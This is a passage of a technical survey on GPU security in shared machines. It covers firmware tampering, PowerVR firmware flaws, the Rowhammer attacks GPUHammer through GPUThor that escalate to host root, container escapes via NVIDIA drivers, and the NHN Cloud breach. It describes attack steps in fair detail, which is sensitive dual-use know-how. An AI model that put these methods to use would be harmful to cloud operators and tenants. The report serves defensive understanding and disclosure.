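The attacker in MOLE already controls the operating system's kernel, as in the 2017 attack. But a TEE is meant to protect data even from a compromised kernel, so MOLE crossed a security boundary, though not the one between two virtual machines.

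Hasan extends the warning to cloud accelerators, but the evidence concerns Mali GPUs. Lu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's chips verify their firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its GPU scheduler.

### FAARM: checking the firmware before it runs

Checking the firmware's signature before the microcontroller starts would guard against tampering, but Lu and colleagues argue that the check has to happen inside the protected area. They put the firmware-related code at about 60,000 lines, compared with 5,000 for a typical shim-style TEE. Moving all of it inside would sacrifice the small size that makes shim-style TEEs attractive.

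Hasan's proposal moves only the checking and loading. On Arm processors, a program called the *secure monitor* runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system and the hypervisor. In FAARM, the driver still fetches the firmware but must hand it to the monitor, which does the following:

1. It computes a fingerprint (a *hash*) of the firmware and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature on it.

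2. It compares the version number with that of the last firmware it accepted, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old release with known flaws.

3. It writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory itself and locks that memory, so the driver cannot swap the code after the check.

4. It records the new version number.

The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average and the lock another 0.22, for a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with a GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds. The added time looks small, but it was measured in a simulation on Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, and not on a device with a Mali GPU. The simulation also blocked every attack in the tests, but this shows only that the checking logic works as intended. It is still unknown whether a real Mali chip would let the monitor take over the loading and lock the memory. Hasan says that tests on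 hardware are essential and that a lock enforced only by software can't fully prevent tampering while the device powers off and on.

The version rule also needs a correction because, as written, it accepts only firmware newer than the last accepted release. The driver loads the firmware each time the device starts, so the monitor would approve a release once and then reject it at the next start. Accepting an equal version number would fix this.

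### PowerVR: genuine firmware that a guest can misdirect

Signatures would not have prevented a series of flaws in PowerVR GPUs, because the attacker leaves the firmware unchanged. Imagination Technologies designs these GPUs and supplies them with a driver kit that includes the firmware. Cyber Security News' *GPU Driver Vulnerabilities in Imagination Let Attackers Gain Kernel Access Remotely* describes the company's technology as powering mobile, automotive and consumer electronics. Data centres do not normally use PowerVR GPUs for machine learning, but these GPUs can serve several virtual machines at once. A carmaker, for example, could run the instrument display and the entertainment system as separate guests on one chip.

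Each guest has its own driver and its own share of GPU memory, but all guests use the same firmware. A guest's driver communicates with the firmware through a region of memory that both can write to. The guest places commands there, along with records that the firmware consults while carrying them out. Some of this data determines where the firmware reads or writes next. If the firmware uses it without checking that the resulting address is inside that guest's memory, the guest can make the firmware access another guest's memory. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that a less privileged one can trick into misusing its powers. The page tables that confine the guest's own GPU programs don't prevent this, because the firmware makes the access.

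The clearest case is CVE-2024-46975, in which a guest's kernel misuses the shared memory to write into another guest's GPU memory, according to the official description in Tenable's *CVE-2024-46975* (2025). The title of Imagination's advisory suggests that the guest could choose which set of page tables the firmware would use. If so, the firmware could be writing to a valid address in the wrong guest's address space.

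CVE-2024-47893 let a guest read and write outside its own GPU memory. NIST's *CVE-2024-47893* (2025) classifies the fault as an out-of-range pointer offset, meaning the firmware added a distance to a starting address and ended up outside the permitted area. An Imagination advisory with the same description traces the fault to memory shared by the driver and the firmware, in systems that use virtualization or a TEE.

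They were not isolated mistakes. Imagination Technologies' *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world* (2026), a page that collects the company's advisories, has at least 15 from 2025 in which a guest could misuse the firmware. In 13 of them, the guest could read or write memory outside its share. The other two concern access to the GPU itself. This table shows five of the 15:

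| Flaw | Advisory | What a guest could do | Driver kits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-46975 | February 2025 | Write to another guest's GPU memory | 1.15 to 24.3 |
| CVE-2024-47893 | May 2025 | Read and write outside its own GPU memory | Include 1.18 |
| CVE-2025-46708 | June 2025 | Keep other guests' work off the GPU | Up to 24.1 |
| CVE-2025-46707 | June 2025 | Use the GPU after the firmware had closed its connection | Up to 23.3 |
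| CVE-2025-58407 | November 2025 | Read or write outside its memory, escaping the virtual machine | Include 25.2 |

Imagination fixed all five in the firmware. The last one shows why adding a check may not be enough. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-58407*, the guest exploited a gap between when the firmware checked a value and when it used it. The guest can write to the shared memory during that gap, so it can supply a harmless value for the check and replace it before the firmware uses it. Imagination fixed this by making the firmware validate the memory settings at the time of use. Firmware can also copy a value into private memory, then check and use only the copy.

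The same kind of mistake appeared again in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45203* (2026) describes firmware that checked a command's size and then read it again. The attacker was the kernel of the host's own virtual machine, not a guest, and the attack caused a write outside the memory that this kernel was allowed to use.

Fixes take time to reach devices. Vulners' *CVE-2024-46975* (2025) lists version 25.1 of the driver kit as unaffected and links the flaw to Android and Samsung security notices from May 2025, more than two months after Imagination's advisory. Imagination also had to correct some of its fixes. Its fix for CVE-2024-47893 could trigger unexpected GPU resets on version 1.18, and its fix for LeftoverLocals was incomplete and needed further changes in June 2025.

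Public evidence of attacks is lacking. Radical Notion, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, counts 104 published flaws in Imagination's products since 2023. None of them appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but an attack between two guests inside a car or a phone could easily go unnoticed and so never be listed.

PowerVR chips also had a more direct route from the GPU to the rest of the machine. Phone chips generally have no separate GPU memory, so the GPU and CPU share the same physical memory. According to several of Imagination's advisories, ordinary programs could make the GPU write to arbitrary physical pages, including those used by the operating system's kernel. The kernel-mode driver mistakenly let programs tamper with lists of page addresses that the GPU relied on. *Skin in the game*, a conference talk by fish and Ling on GPU memory management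 in Android devices, demonstrated that such flaws can give an attacker full control of a phone.

### Signed firmware and open firmware

The case for signed firmware rests on attacks like MOLE and the one from 2017. Both depended on loading the attacker's own code, which a sound signature check at start-up would have blocked. The PowerVR flaws support the case for open firmware. Most of them came from missing checks on values that a guest controls, and a reviewer can find such omissions much more easily in source code than in a binary.

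Keeping firmware source closed offers some protection. Zhu and colleagues got furthest with the microcode whose source was public and had only partial results with NVIDIA's official microcode, but they note that anyone could extract the official version and use it to build a modified one. Lu and colleagues learned how Mali's closed firmware worked by reverse engineering it. Closed source also makes independent review harder, and a determined attacker may have more time and money than a volunteer reviewer.

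Closed designs can also mislead people who build on them. Zhu and colleagues examined PixelVault, a proposal to keep encryption keys in a GPU's registers, out of reach of a compromised operating system. Its designers relied partly on nobody being able to attach a debugger to a running GPU program that had not been prepared for debugging. The hardware did not prevent this. NVIDIA's software lacked the feature until a later release of CUDA added it. With better documentation, the designers might have seen that they were relying on a missing software feature.

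Outsiders could not review the firmware for Arm's Mali GPUs, and the GPUs did not check where it came from. Lu and colleagues say that the firmware passes from Arm to device makers under confidentiality agreements, and then to developers and users. Some device makers posted it on GitHub, where an attacker could offer a tampered copy under a similar name.

A vendor can publish its firmware's source code and still build GPUs that run only the versions it has signed. AMD does part of this by publishing documentation for its GPU scheduler while blocking modified firmware. Publishing the source would help attackers as well as reviewers look for mistakes, and reviewers would need some way to confirm that the signed binary came from the source they had read. Because the GPU would run only signed firmware, an operator who found a missing check could not install a corrected version until the vendor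 had signed one, and might have to stop sharing the GPU in the meantime.

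## GPUBreach: from flipped memory bits to control of the host

Signature checks on firmware do not cover the messages that the running firmware sends to the driver. In *GPUBreach*, researchers at the University of Toronto forged such messages and took over the host's kernel without altering the firmware. Their program needed only permission to run ordinary CUDA code on the GPU, which most machine-learning programs on NVIDIA hardware have. The attack began by flipping single bits in GPU memory through a hardware weakness called *Rowhammer*.

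### Flipping bits by reading the rows next to them

GPU memory, like a computer's main memory, is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their charge leak faster. The chip regularly restores the charge in every row, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many NVIDIA cards. If a program activates one row thousands of times within that period, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. Page tables can't prevent this because the program never accesses the neighbouring row.

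Researchers have used Rowhammer against CPUs for more than a decade. Memory makers responded with a defence inside the chip that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers evade it by also activating many decoy rows.

GPUs were harder to attack because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows, and GPU memory responds more slowly than CPU memory and refreshes more often. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame these obstacles on an RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that some clouds also rent out. They flipped eight bits across four *banks*, sections of the memory that each have their own rows.

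On the attack's website, Lin and colleagues report that flipping a single bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. One bit can have this effect because, in a common 16-bit format for storing fractions, flipping the highest bit of a weight's exponent changes the weight by a factor of 65,536.

### From damaged weights to page tables

Corrupting another user's model harms that user but doesn't give the attacker access to their data. To get access, attackers targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each page is located and are stored in GPU memory. Flipping one bit of a recorded location shifts it by a fixed distance, between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes for the flips that GPUBreach could use, and the GPU then sends the program's reads and writes to the wrong page. If that page contains another of the attacker's page tables,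 the attacker can rewrite the table and reach any address in GPU memory.

Three teams published attacks of this kind in spring 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues focused on producing more flips, because most flips are useless for this purpose. Only 16 of the 128 bits in a page-table entry move the location by a suitable distance, so 12.5% of flips hit a useful position. The driver also never puts page tables and user data in the same 2-megabyte block, so the attacker's rows must lie across a block boundary from the row under attack. About 37.5% of neighbouring rows do. Together, these conditions would leave about 4.7% of flips usable, but the measured share was 9.2%, because rows with distant addresses can be physical neighbours. At that rate, the eight flips in GPUHammer would on average have included less than one usable flip.

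GDDRHammer also showed that the weakness is common. Hu and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, but on none of the eight cards they tested from the next generation, Ada. Their full attack took about a minute on average and gave an ordinary GPU program read and write access to all of the host's memory.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues reached the same goal by corrupting the page directory, a higher level of the GPU's page tables. According to Tom's Hardware, they produced 202 bit flips on an RTX A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

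GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes this as the default in BIOS settings, so many workstations are exposed. A host that gives GPUs to guests by passthrough normally has the IOMMU on, so neither attack threatened such a host if it was correctly configured.

### GPUBreach inside the GPU

GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000 in a workstation running Ubuntu, with ECC off. The part of the attack that takes place inside the GPU has four stages:

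1. The attacker searches the card for weak cells. In tests, this took 3.5 hours for each of six banks and found 34 flips, nine of them in useful positions.

2. The attacker gets the driver to place a page table on one of the weak cells. The driver initially keeps page tables well away from user data, but once their 2-megabyte region is full, it takes more space from the same pool as user data. Filling the region with entries for ordinary 2-megabyte pages would require 256 gigabytes of memory. With unified virtual memory, the attacker could make the driver use 4-kilobyte pages instead, and then 1 gigabyte was enough.

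3. The attacker hammers its own data in the neighbouring rows until the bit flips. An entry in the attacker's page table now points somewhere else. About 44% of attempts produced a usable destination, so the attacker usually had to try two or three times.

4. The attacker frees the page at that destination and gets the driver to put another page table there. By rewriting this table, the attacker can read and change all of the GPU's memory.

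After the initial search, these stages took an average of 17 seconds. The attacker could not see where the driver placed page tables, but could infer it from timing. When GPU memory is almost full, creating a new page table forces the driver to move a page of data to the host, which causes a noticeable delay.

Lin and colleagues then used this access to attack other programs on the card. They first tried to steal private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, while copying the whole memory took more than 10 seconds, so the attacker had to know where to look. To find the location, the attacker used the fact that NVIDIA's software fills freed memory with zeros to protect against the leftover-data attacks described earlier. The attacker filled memory with nonzero values beforehand,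 then narrowed the search to about 100 pages that later turned to zeros. By reading those pages whenever the victim's memory use changed, the attacker recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 runs.

The second target was machine-learning code. Most models depend on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix arithmetic, whose instructions are also in GPU memory. Lin and colleagues looked for a *branch*, an instruction that decides which code runs next, whose removal would spoil a model's answers without crashing it. They altered branches at random for a day and found none. A systematic search narrowed 5,436 branches to 25 and then to one in less than two hours. Disabling that branch cut the accuracy of five image classifiers, which had ranged from 57% to 80%, to about 0.1%, and changed their running time by less than 7%.

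This sabotage is harder to notice than corrupted weights, because a user can check weights against a stored fingerprint but has no normal way to inspect the instructions a closed library has loaded onto the GPU. A classifier reduced to guessing would still attract attention quickly. The experiment does not show whether an attacker could introduce subtler errors in the same way.

### The buffers that an IOMMU has to leave open

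GPU page tables cover host memory as well as the GPU's own, so an attacker who can rewrite their entries can point the GPU at host memory. The IOMMU, when enabled, blocks most of these accesses, but the GPU can still reach some buffers that it uses to communicate with the driver. The GSP writes messages for the driver in these buffers, and the GPU's memory management unit uses them to report failed memory accesses.

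In normal operation, only these privileged parts of the GPU write to the buffers. The IOMMU can't enforce that rule because it checks which device sent a request, not which part of the device. It therefore can't distinguish a write ordered by a customer's program from a GSP message.

The driver did not make up for this. It used numbers from the buffers as lengths, loop limits and array indices without checking that they were in range. Lin and colleagues read the driver's code and found dozens of such places. Some had a check, but only in debugging builds, not in the version NVIDIA released.

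To gain control of the kernel, the attacker gave a message in the GSP's queue a false length. The driver copied the message into a private buffer too small for it, overwriting the control data next to the buffer. That data included an address to which the driver would later write a number. By choosing both the address and the number, the attacker could change a value in kernel memory, and used this to change the recorded identity of its own process to root. The attack broke the message queue, so the GPU needed a reset, but the kernel kept running.

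The IOMMU worked correctly throughout and kept the GPU from accessing the private buffer or the data beside it. The CPU wrote to them while running the driver in ring 0, and the IOMMU does not check the CPU's accesses. Turning on the IOMMU therefore protects the host's kernel from a subverted GPU only if the driver treats everything in the shared buffers as untrusted.

Thunderclap, a 2019 attack that Lin and colleagues cite, bypassed an IOMMU in a similar way. A malicious peripheral used DMA to exploit weaknesses in the operating system. That attacker had to plug custom hardware into the machine, whereas GPUBreach uses software to turn the machine's own GPU into the malicious device.

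GPUBreach assumes that the attacker can discover where the kernel keeps certain data despite address randomization. Lin and colleagues rely on earlier research for this step. The assumption is reasonable because published side channels have repeatedly defeated the randomization, but a real attacker would need one that works on the target machine.

The attack on the host worked with drivers from the 545 series to the 580 series. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a server card, but the researchers simulated the bit flips on those two GPUs because they had observed none there. Those tests show that the driver flaws are exploitable with either GPU, but not that an attacker could cause the bit flips needed to start the attack.

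### Which machine the attacker controls

In GPUBreach, "host" means the computer whose operating system runs the GPU driver. The tests did not involve a virtual machine, and what an attacker would gain in a cloud depends on where that driver runs.

Containers running directly on a physical machine use the host's driver, so a program that carried out the attack from one container would control the machine and every other container on it. Lin and colleagues name this as one of their main scenarios, along with single-user workstations. Taking over GPU memory alone would expose other tenants of the card, whether they take turns on it or share its compute units at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

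With passthrough, the same steps would give the attacker control of only the guest's kernel, because the driver runs there and the IOMMU still confines the GPU to that guest's memory. A tenant who rents the whole guest already controls that kernel, so the attack gives them no new route to the host. The attack matters more when the guest is supposed to confine untrusted code, such as a program running without administrator rights.

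GPUBreach needs unified virtual memory, which is off in vGPU set-ups where several guests take turns on a GPU or where a running guest can be moved to another machine, so the attack does not work there. NVIDIA supports unified virtual memory with MIG and in its confidential-computing mode, but Lin and colleagues did not test either and list the outcome as unknown. They left MIG and vGPU out of their main study because these are mostly used on server cards with HBM, a different type of memory on which nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack from a GPU.

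### What ECC does, and what it costs

The attack also required ECC to be off. Turning ECC on was NVIDIA's main recommendation against Rowhammer, and it stopped all the attacks up to and including GPUBreach because they rarely flipped two bits close together.

When the GPU reads a block of data, it recalculates ECC's extra bits, or check bits, and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the GPU flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the GPU can detect the error but can't locate the flipped bits. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else. In that case, the GPU flips a correct bit, records a successful repair and passes on data with four wrong bits.

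On cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an RTX A6000, and slows some work by up to 10%. Many operators leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out RTX A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

### GPUThor

In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that ECC was not a sufficient defence either. Earlier GPU attacks had activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage, so much of the hammering was wasted. Attackers on CPUs had long since stopped doing this, but GPU hardware merges repeated requests for the same row into a single activation, so requesting a row more often had little effect. Lin and colleagues found a way to avoid the merging. They also discovered that the chip's own defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not at every interval as earlier attackers had assumed,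 which left much longer periods for hammering.

The number of flips rose enormously:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Furthest result | Protections switched on at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged a model's weights | None needed defeating beyond the chip's own |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Neither ECC nor IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | IOMMU |
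| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | Neither ECC nor IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |

These flip rates come from different cards and different tests. Hu and colleagues found that even cards of the same model varied from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte under identical hammering. The GPUThor team made a fairer comparison by running two methods on the same RTX A6000. GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips, and the team's new method produced 57,247, about 2,600 times as many.

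With ECC off, the whole attack, including the search for a usable bit flip, took about a minute each on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The same attack had taken almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's hammering method. An attacker therefore no longer needs a day of undisturbed access, so machines that seemed safe because of that requirement are much less safe.

As the number of flips rose, more of them also fell close together. With ECC still off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes across the four cards, and two cases of three. Both triple flips were on the A5000.

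The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the other three GPUs were in a cloud that did not let customers enable it. Hammering four banks of the A6000 with ECC on produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected without detecting the mistake. They found a way to use each kind of error in an attack.

The unnoticed error was more useful to the attacker, because the attacker's program kept running with a corrupted page-table entry, as if ECC had been off. The program could then continue with the method from GPUBreach, which gave root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

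When an error is detected, the driver stops every program on the GPU, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. In that time, the GPU continues to use the corrupted data, including page-table entries. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Ten milliseconds was too short for the method from GPUBreach but long enough to overwrite host memory directly, which took less than one millisecond. Because this second route accesses host memory directly, it works only with the IOMMU off.

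Preparing either attack took about four days, since the attacker had to find cells that would flip together without setting off the errors too early. ECC corrects single flips, but the corrections can be detected through timing. A GPU program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 when the GPU had to report a corrected error to the driver. After this preparation, the attack itself took less than two minutes.

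The result with both protections on rests on one triple flip, found in a test of four of the card's 384 banks. This proves that ECC can fail in this way, but one flip is too few to estimate how often an attacker would find another on a different A6000. The two triple flips on the A5000 suggest that the failure is not peculiar to one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack reached root with ECC on for all four cards, whereas The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly limits this to the A6000.

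NVIDIA keeps its ECC scheme secret. From the pattern of errors, Lin and colleagues infer that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data, and that it corrects any single flip and detects any double flip. The arithmetic does not quite allow this. To correct any single flip in *k* bits of data, *r* check bits need a different pattern for every possible position, including their own, and one more for "no error":

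2^r ≥ k + r + 1

For 16 bytes, *k* is 128. Eight check bits are enough to correct any single flip, since 256 is more than 137, but detecting every double flip as well requires a ninth bit. Either the real scheme differs from the reconstruction, or some double flips also go unnoticed, which would make ECC weaker than it appears because double flips were far more common than triple ones.

### Crashing and wearing out a card

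An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. On the A6000, hammering with ECC on caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped all work on the GPU until it was reset. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, a figure Lin and colleagues take from an earlier study of GPU failures, the attack would make the machine unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

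The damage can also outlast the attacker's session. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has only eight spares, and a ninth error in the same bank flags the card as eligible for replacement. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues warn that dishonest owners could use this to claim free replacements.

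A hostile tenant might do the same to an operator. The risk also applies to passthrough, because the IOMMU and the hypervisor can't control how often a guest's GPU activates rows in its own memory. The next tenant could then receive a card with no spare rows left in some banks, and errors in those banks would return after every reset.

NVIDIA server cards from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which should let other tenants keep working. This does not protect against errors that the GPU does not detect.

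### Data-centre memory

When GPUThor appeared, still nobody had flipped bits in a GPU's HBM. Lin and colleagues tried the new method on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2, and found no flips. They also found none on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 or several Ada-generation workstation cards. The A10 and L4, both common in clouds, use GDDR6, so the type of memory alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable.

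These tests were much smaller than those on the four vulnerable cards. They covered one gigabyte of memory per card and used hammering patterns that the researchers had developed for different chips. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other cards may have a different built-in defence, which another pattern might defeat. GPUHammer found only 23 flips on an RTX A4000 in four days of hammering, and GPUThor later found more than 18,000 in the same time, so a negative result may be due to the method as well as the card.

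According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that cards from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected. HBM3 and GDDR7, the memory on many of the newest cards, have an additional layer of error correction inside the chips. This makes bit flips harder to observe, but researchers have already defeated a similar layer in the DDR5 memory used by CPUs.

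### How NVIDIA and the clouds responded

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice, which recommends ECC. Google paid a $600 reward.

They reported GPUThor to the same companies on 29 April 2026 and told the provider of their rented cards that ECC was off. NVIDIA asked them not to publish until 25 August and, according to The Next Web, issued a security notice on 21 August. The code for GPUBreach was already public, and the GPUThor exploit code was due for release on 15 November.

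Customers can do little on their own if the provider controls the ECC setting. An operator can turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, which together still block most of the known attacks and force an attacker to prepare for days. During that time, the operator can watch for signs of hammering, such as a sudden increase in corrected errors or replaced rows. Lin and colleagues caution that the corrected-error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that an undetected triple flip never triggers a row replacement.

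### Fixing the driver, the page tables and the memory

The quickest fix for the last stage of GPUBreach would be for the driver to copy each message from the GPU into private memory and check every length and position in the copy before using it. Copying first prevents the message from changing between the check and the use, which guests could exploit in PowerVR firmware. The fix would keep a compromised GPU from taking over the kernel through these flaws, but would not protect other tenants' data in GPU memory. NVIDIA would also have to find and correct dozens of places in a large driver. The GPUBreach paper proposes this fix, but when the same group carried out GPUThor, the old method of attacking the driver still worked on their machine.

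A second fix would keep page tables permanently away from user data, so that an attacker's rows are never next to them. The driver already does this at first and stops only when the initial region is full, so the change looks modest. But the driver would have to reserve enough space for the largest number of page tables that programs might need. The fix would also leave other data exposed, including the model weights that GPUHammer attacked. Neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor reports that NVIDIA has adopted it.

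Operators could also turn off unified virtual memory to remove the small pages GPUBreach depends on, but programs that use the feature would stop working. This would not affect GDDRHammer, because it attacks the page tables for ordinary 2-megabyte pages.

The most thorough fixes are in the memory itself. One is to count the activations of every row and refresh its neighbours before any bit can flip, so decoys would have no effect. Another is to store a cryptographic fingerprint with each page-table entry, so that the GPU would reject an altered entry however many bits had changed. Stronger error correction would also help, but it would use more memory and reduce speed further. Some cards with GDDR6X memory already have a mechanism that gives the chip extra time for refreshes when a program activates rows heavily. None of these changes can be made to the RTX A6000 cards now in use, because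 they require different chips.

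## Attacks on the GPU driver from containers, and the NHN Cloud breach

GPUBreach needed a vulnerable memory chip and hours of preparation before it could send the GPU driver a malformed message, but a program in a container can call the host's driver directly. If the driver mishandles a call, the program may gain control of the host's kernel, and with it every other container on the machine.

### How a container reaches the host's driver

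A container needs access to the host driver's *device files* to call the driver. A program opens a device file and sends requests through it, each with a command number and some data. The kernel passes each request to the driver, which handles it in ring 0.

The driver must accept such requests from ordinary programs for CUDA to work. Quarkslab, a French security company, notes that users without special privileges can make most of the driver's calls, although NVIDIA meant those calls for its own closed libraries. An attacker can bypass the libraries and send requests that they never would, much as Qian did with messages to the vGPU manager.

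Quarkslab found two bugs in the open-source version of the driver, one in its main module and one in the module that manages unified virtual memory. Its proof of concept let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory. Kernel memory holds the limits on what a container can see and use, so an attacker who can write there can remove those limits.

As with GPUBreach, such bugs give an attacker only the guest's kernel if the driver runs in a guest. Severity scores can fail to reflect where the driver runs. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33219, a flaw in the Linux driver in which a number too large for its field wraps around to a small one. The flaw affects four series of the driver, from 535 to 590, and might let an attacker run code with higher privileges. It scores 7.8, the usual score for a local flaw whose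 damage stays within one security domain, although on a machine that runs several customers' containers the damage would extend beyond that domain.

Operators of shared machines have reason to treat driver updates as urgent. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed flaws in its drivers and in two programs for running AI models. The Linux driver flaws were the most relevant to members of OSG, a network through which research institutions share computing power, according to OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026).

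### The Container Toolkit flaw

Attackers can also target the software that sets up the container. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the device files and the matching user-mode libraries available inside a new container. Some of its steps, called *hooks*, run on the host with high privileges before the customer's program starts.

In July 2025, The Hacker News reported a flaw in these hooks, CVE-2025-23266, which the Google-owned security company Wiz had disclosed as NVIDIAScape. NVIDIA gave it a severity score of 9.0 and said an attacker could run code "with elevated permissions". Hooks are risky because the customer chooses the container's files and settings. If those can influence which code a hook runs, the customer's code runs with the hook's privileges on the host.

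The flaw was in software that runs on the CPU, and the attack did not use the GPU's memory, its firmware or the kernel-mode driver. MIG, ECC and the IOMMU therefore offered no protection. An attacker needed a way to influence how the container was set up, for example by supplying a prepared container image, which managed AI services often let customers do.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. According to BeyondMachines, operators who could not update immediately could disable the vulnerable hook, which handles compatibility between CUDA versions. BeyondMachines considered the flaw simple to exploit but knew of no real attacks at the time.

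This was the toolkit's third serious escape flaw in ten months, as The Hacker News' coverage shows:

| Reported | Flaw | Score | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | CVE-2024-0132: a crafted image could reach the host's files | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| February 2025 | CVE-2025-23359: a way around the first fix | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266: a hook could run an attacker's code | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |

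The first two flaws, like some of the PowerVR firmware flaws, involved a gap between checking something and using it. An operator who installed the September 2024 update promptly was still exposed to the second flaw until February. In April 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported that the original fix was incomplete.

### A driver flaw on Azure

Valentina Palmiotti and Samuel Lovejoy of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team found a flaw in NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver. They used it to escape from a container in a live Azure AI environment and take control of the host. They presented the attack in *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), a talk at the security conference Hexacon.

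The flaw was a *race condition*, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of operations that run at once. It led to a *double free*, in which the driver releases the same block of memory twice. This can happen when two requests involve the same object and the driver does not make one wait for the other. The kernel may then allocate the block for two uses at the same time. If the attacker controls the data written for one use, and the kernel stores addresses or permissions in the block for the other, the attacker can change those addresses or permissions.

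Race conditions are hard to find by ordinary testing because they may appear only when two operations overlap by a tiny fraction of a second. An attacker can repeat the same pair of requests until the timing works, as long as failed attempts do not crash the machine.

The target was a "serverless" service, in which customers submit work and the provider chooses the machines that run it. Several customers' containers may share a machine, so the talk's description lists attacks on other tenants among the consequences. Control of the host makes such attacks possible, but it does not show that the researchers read another customer's data. The host may itself have been a virtual machine, as is common in cloud services. In that case, the researchers controlled the virtual machine and its containers but had not reached the hypervisor.

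The two demonstrations call for different repairs, because updating either the toolkit or the driver does not fix a flaw in the other. Restricting the calls a container may make to the driver could block some driver attacks, but not an attack on a hook, because the hook runs before the customer's program.

### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud is one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. On 6 December 2026, it disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into containers in its Gwangju region, and that it had found malware there. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the Gwangju site has operated since October 2023 and runs AI work for about 200 institutions and commercial clients. NHN Cloud lists more than 7,200 customers across all its sites, including the Bank of Korea, according to ThreatRoundup.

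Two days later, the payment service Payco, which belongs to the same corporate group, announced a large data theft. Its notice appears in HuffPost Korea's report by 김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*. The newspaper Herald Business connected the two events on 9 December, in an article by 차 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*. Together, the reports give this timeline:

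| Date and local time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 | First known intrusion attempt | NHN Cloud and Payco |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms unauthorized access and malware | NHN Cloud |
| 5 December, about 14:00 to 18:00 | Personal data leaves Payco's systems | Payco |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud informs customers | NHN Cloud |
| 6 December, about 16:00 | Payco notices the theft | Payco |
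| 8 December | Payco announces the theft | Payco |

The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) reported on 8 December that the theft affected about 5.7 million Payco users and 360,000 merchants. Early reports that no personal data had leaked are therefore out of date. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) correctly said on 7 December that nobody had confirmed a leak.

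According to 김, Payco said that the stolen names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers were encrypted and that the attackers had not obtained the keys. Dates of birth, sex, nationality and an identifier used to link a person's records across services were not encrypted. For some users, the attackers also took encrypted resident registration numbers and copies of identity documents.

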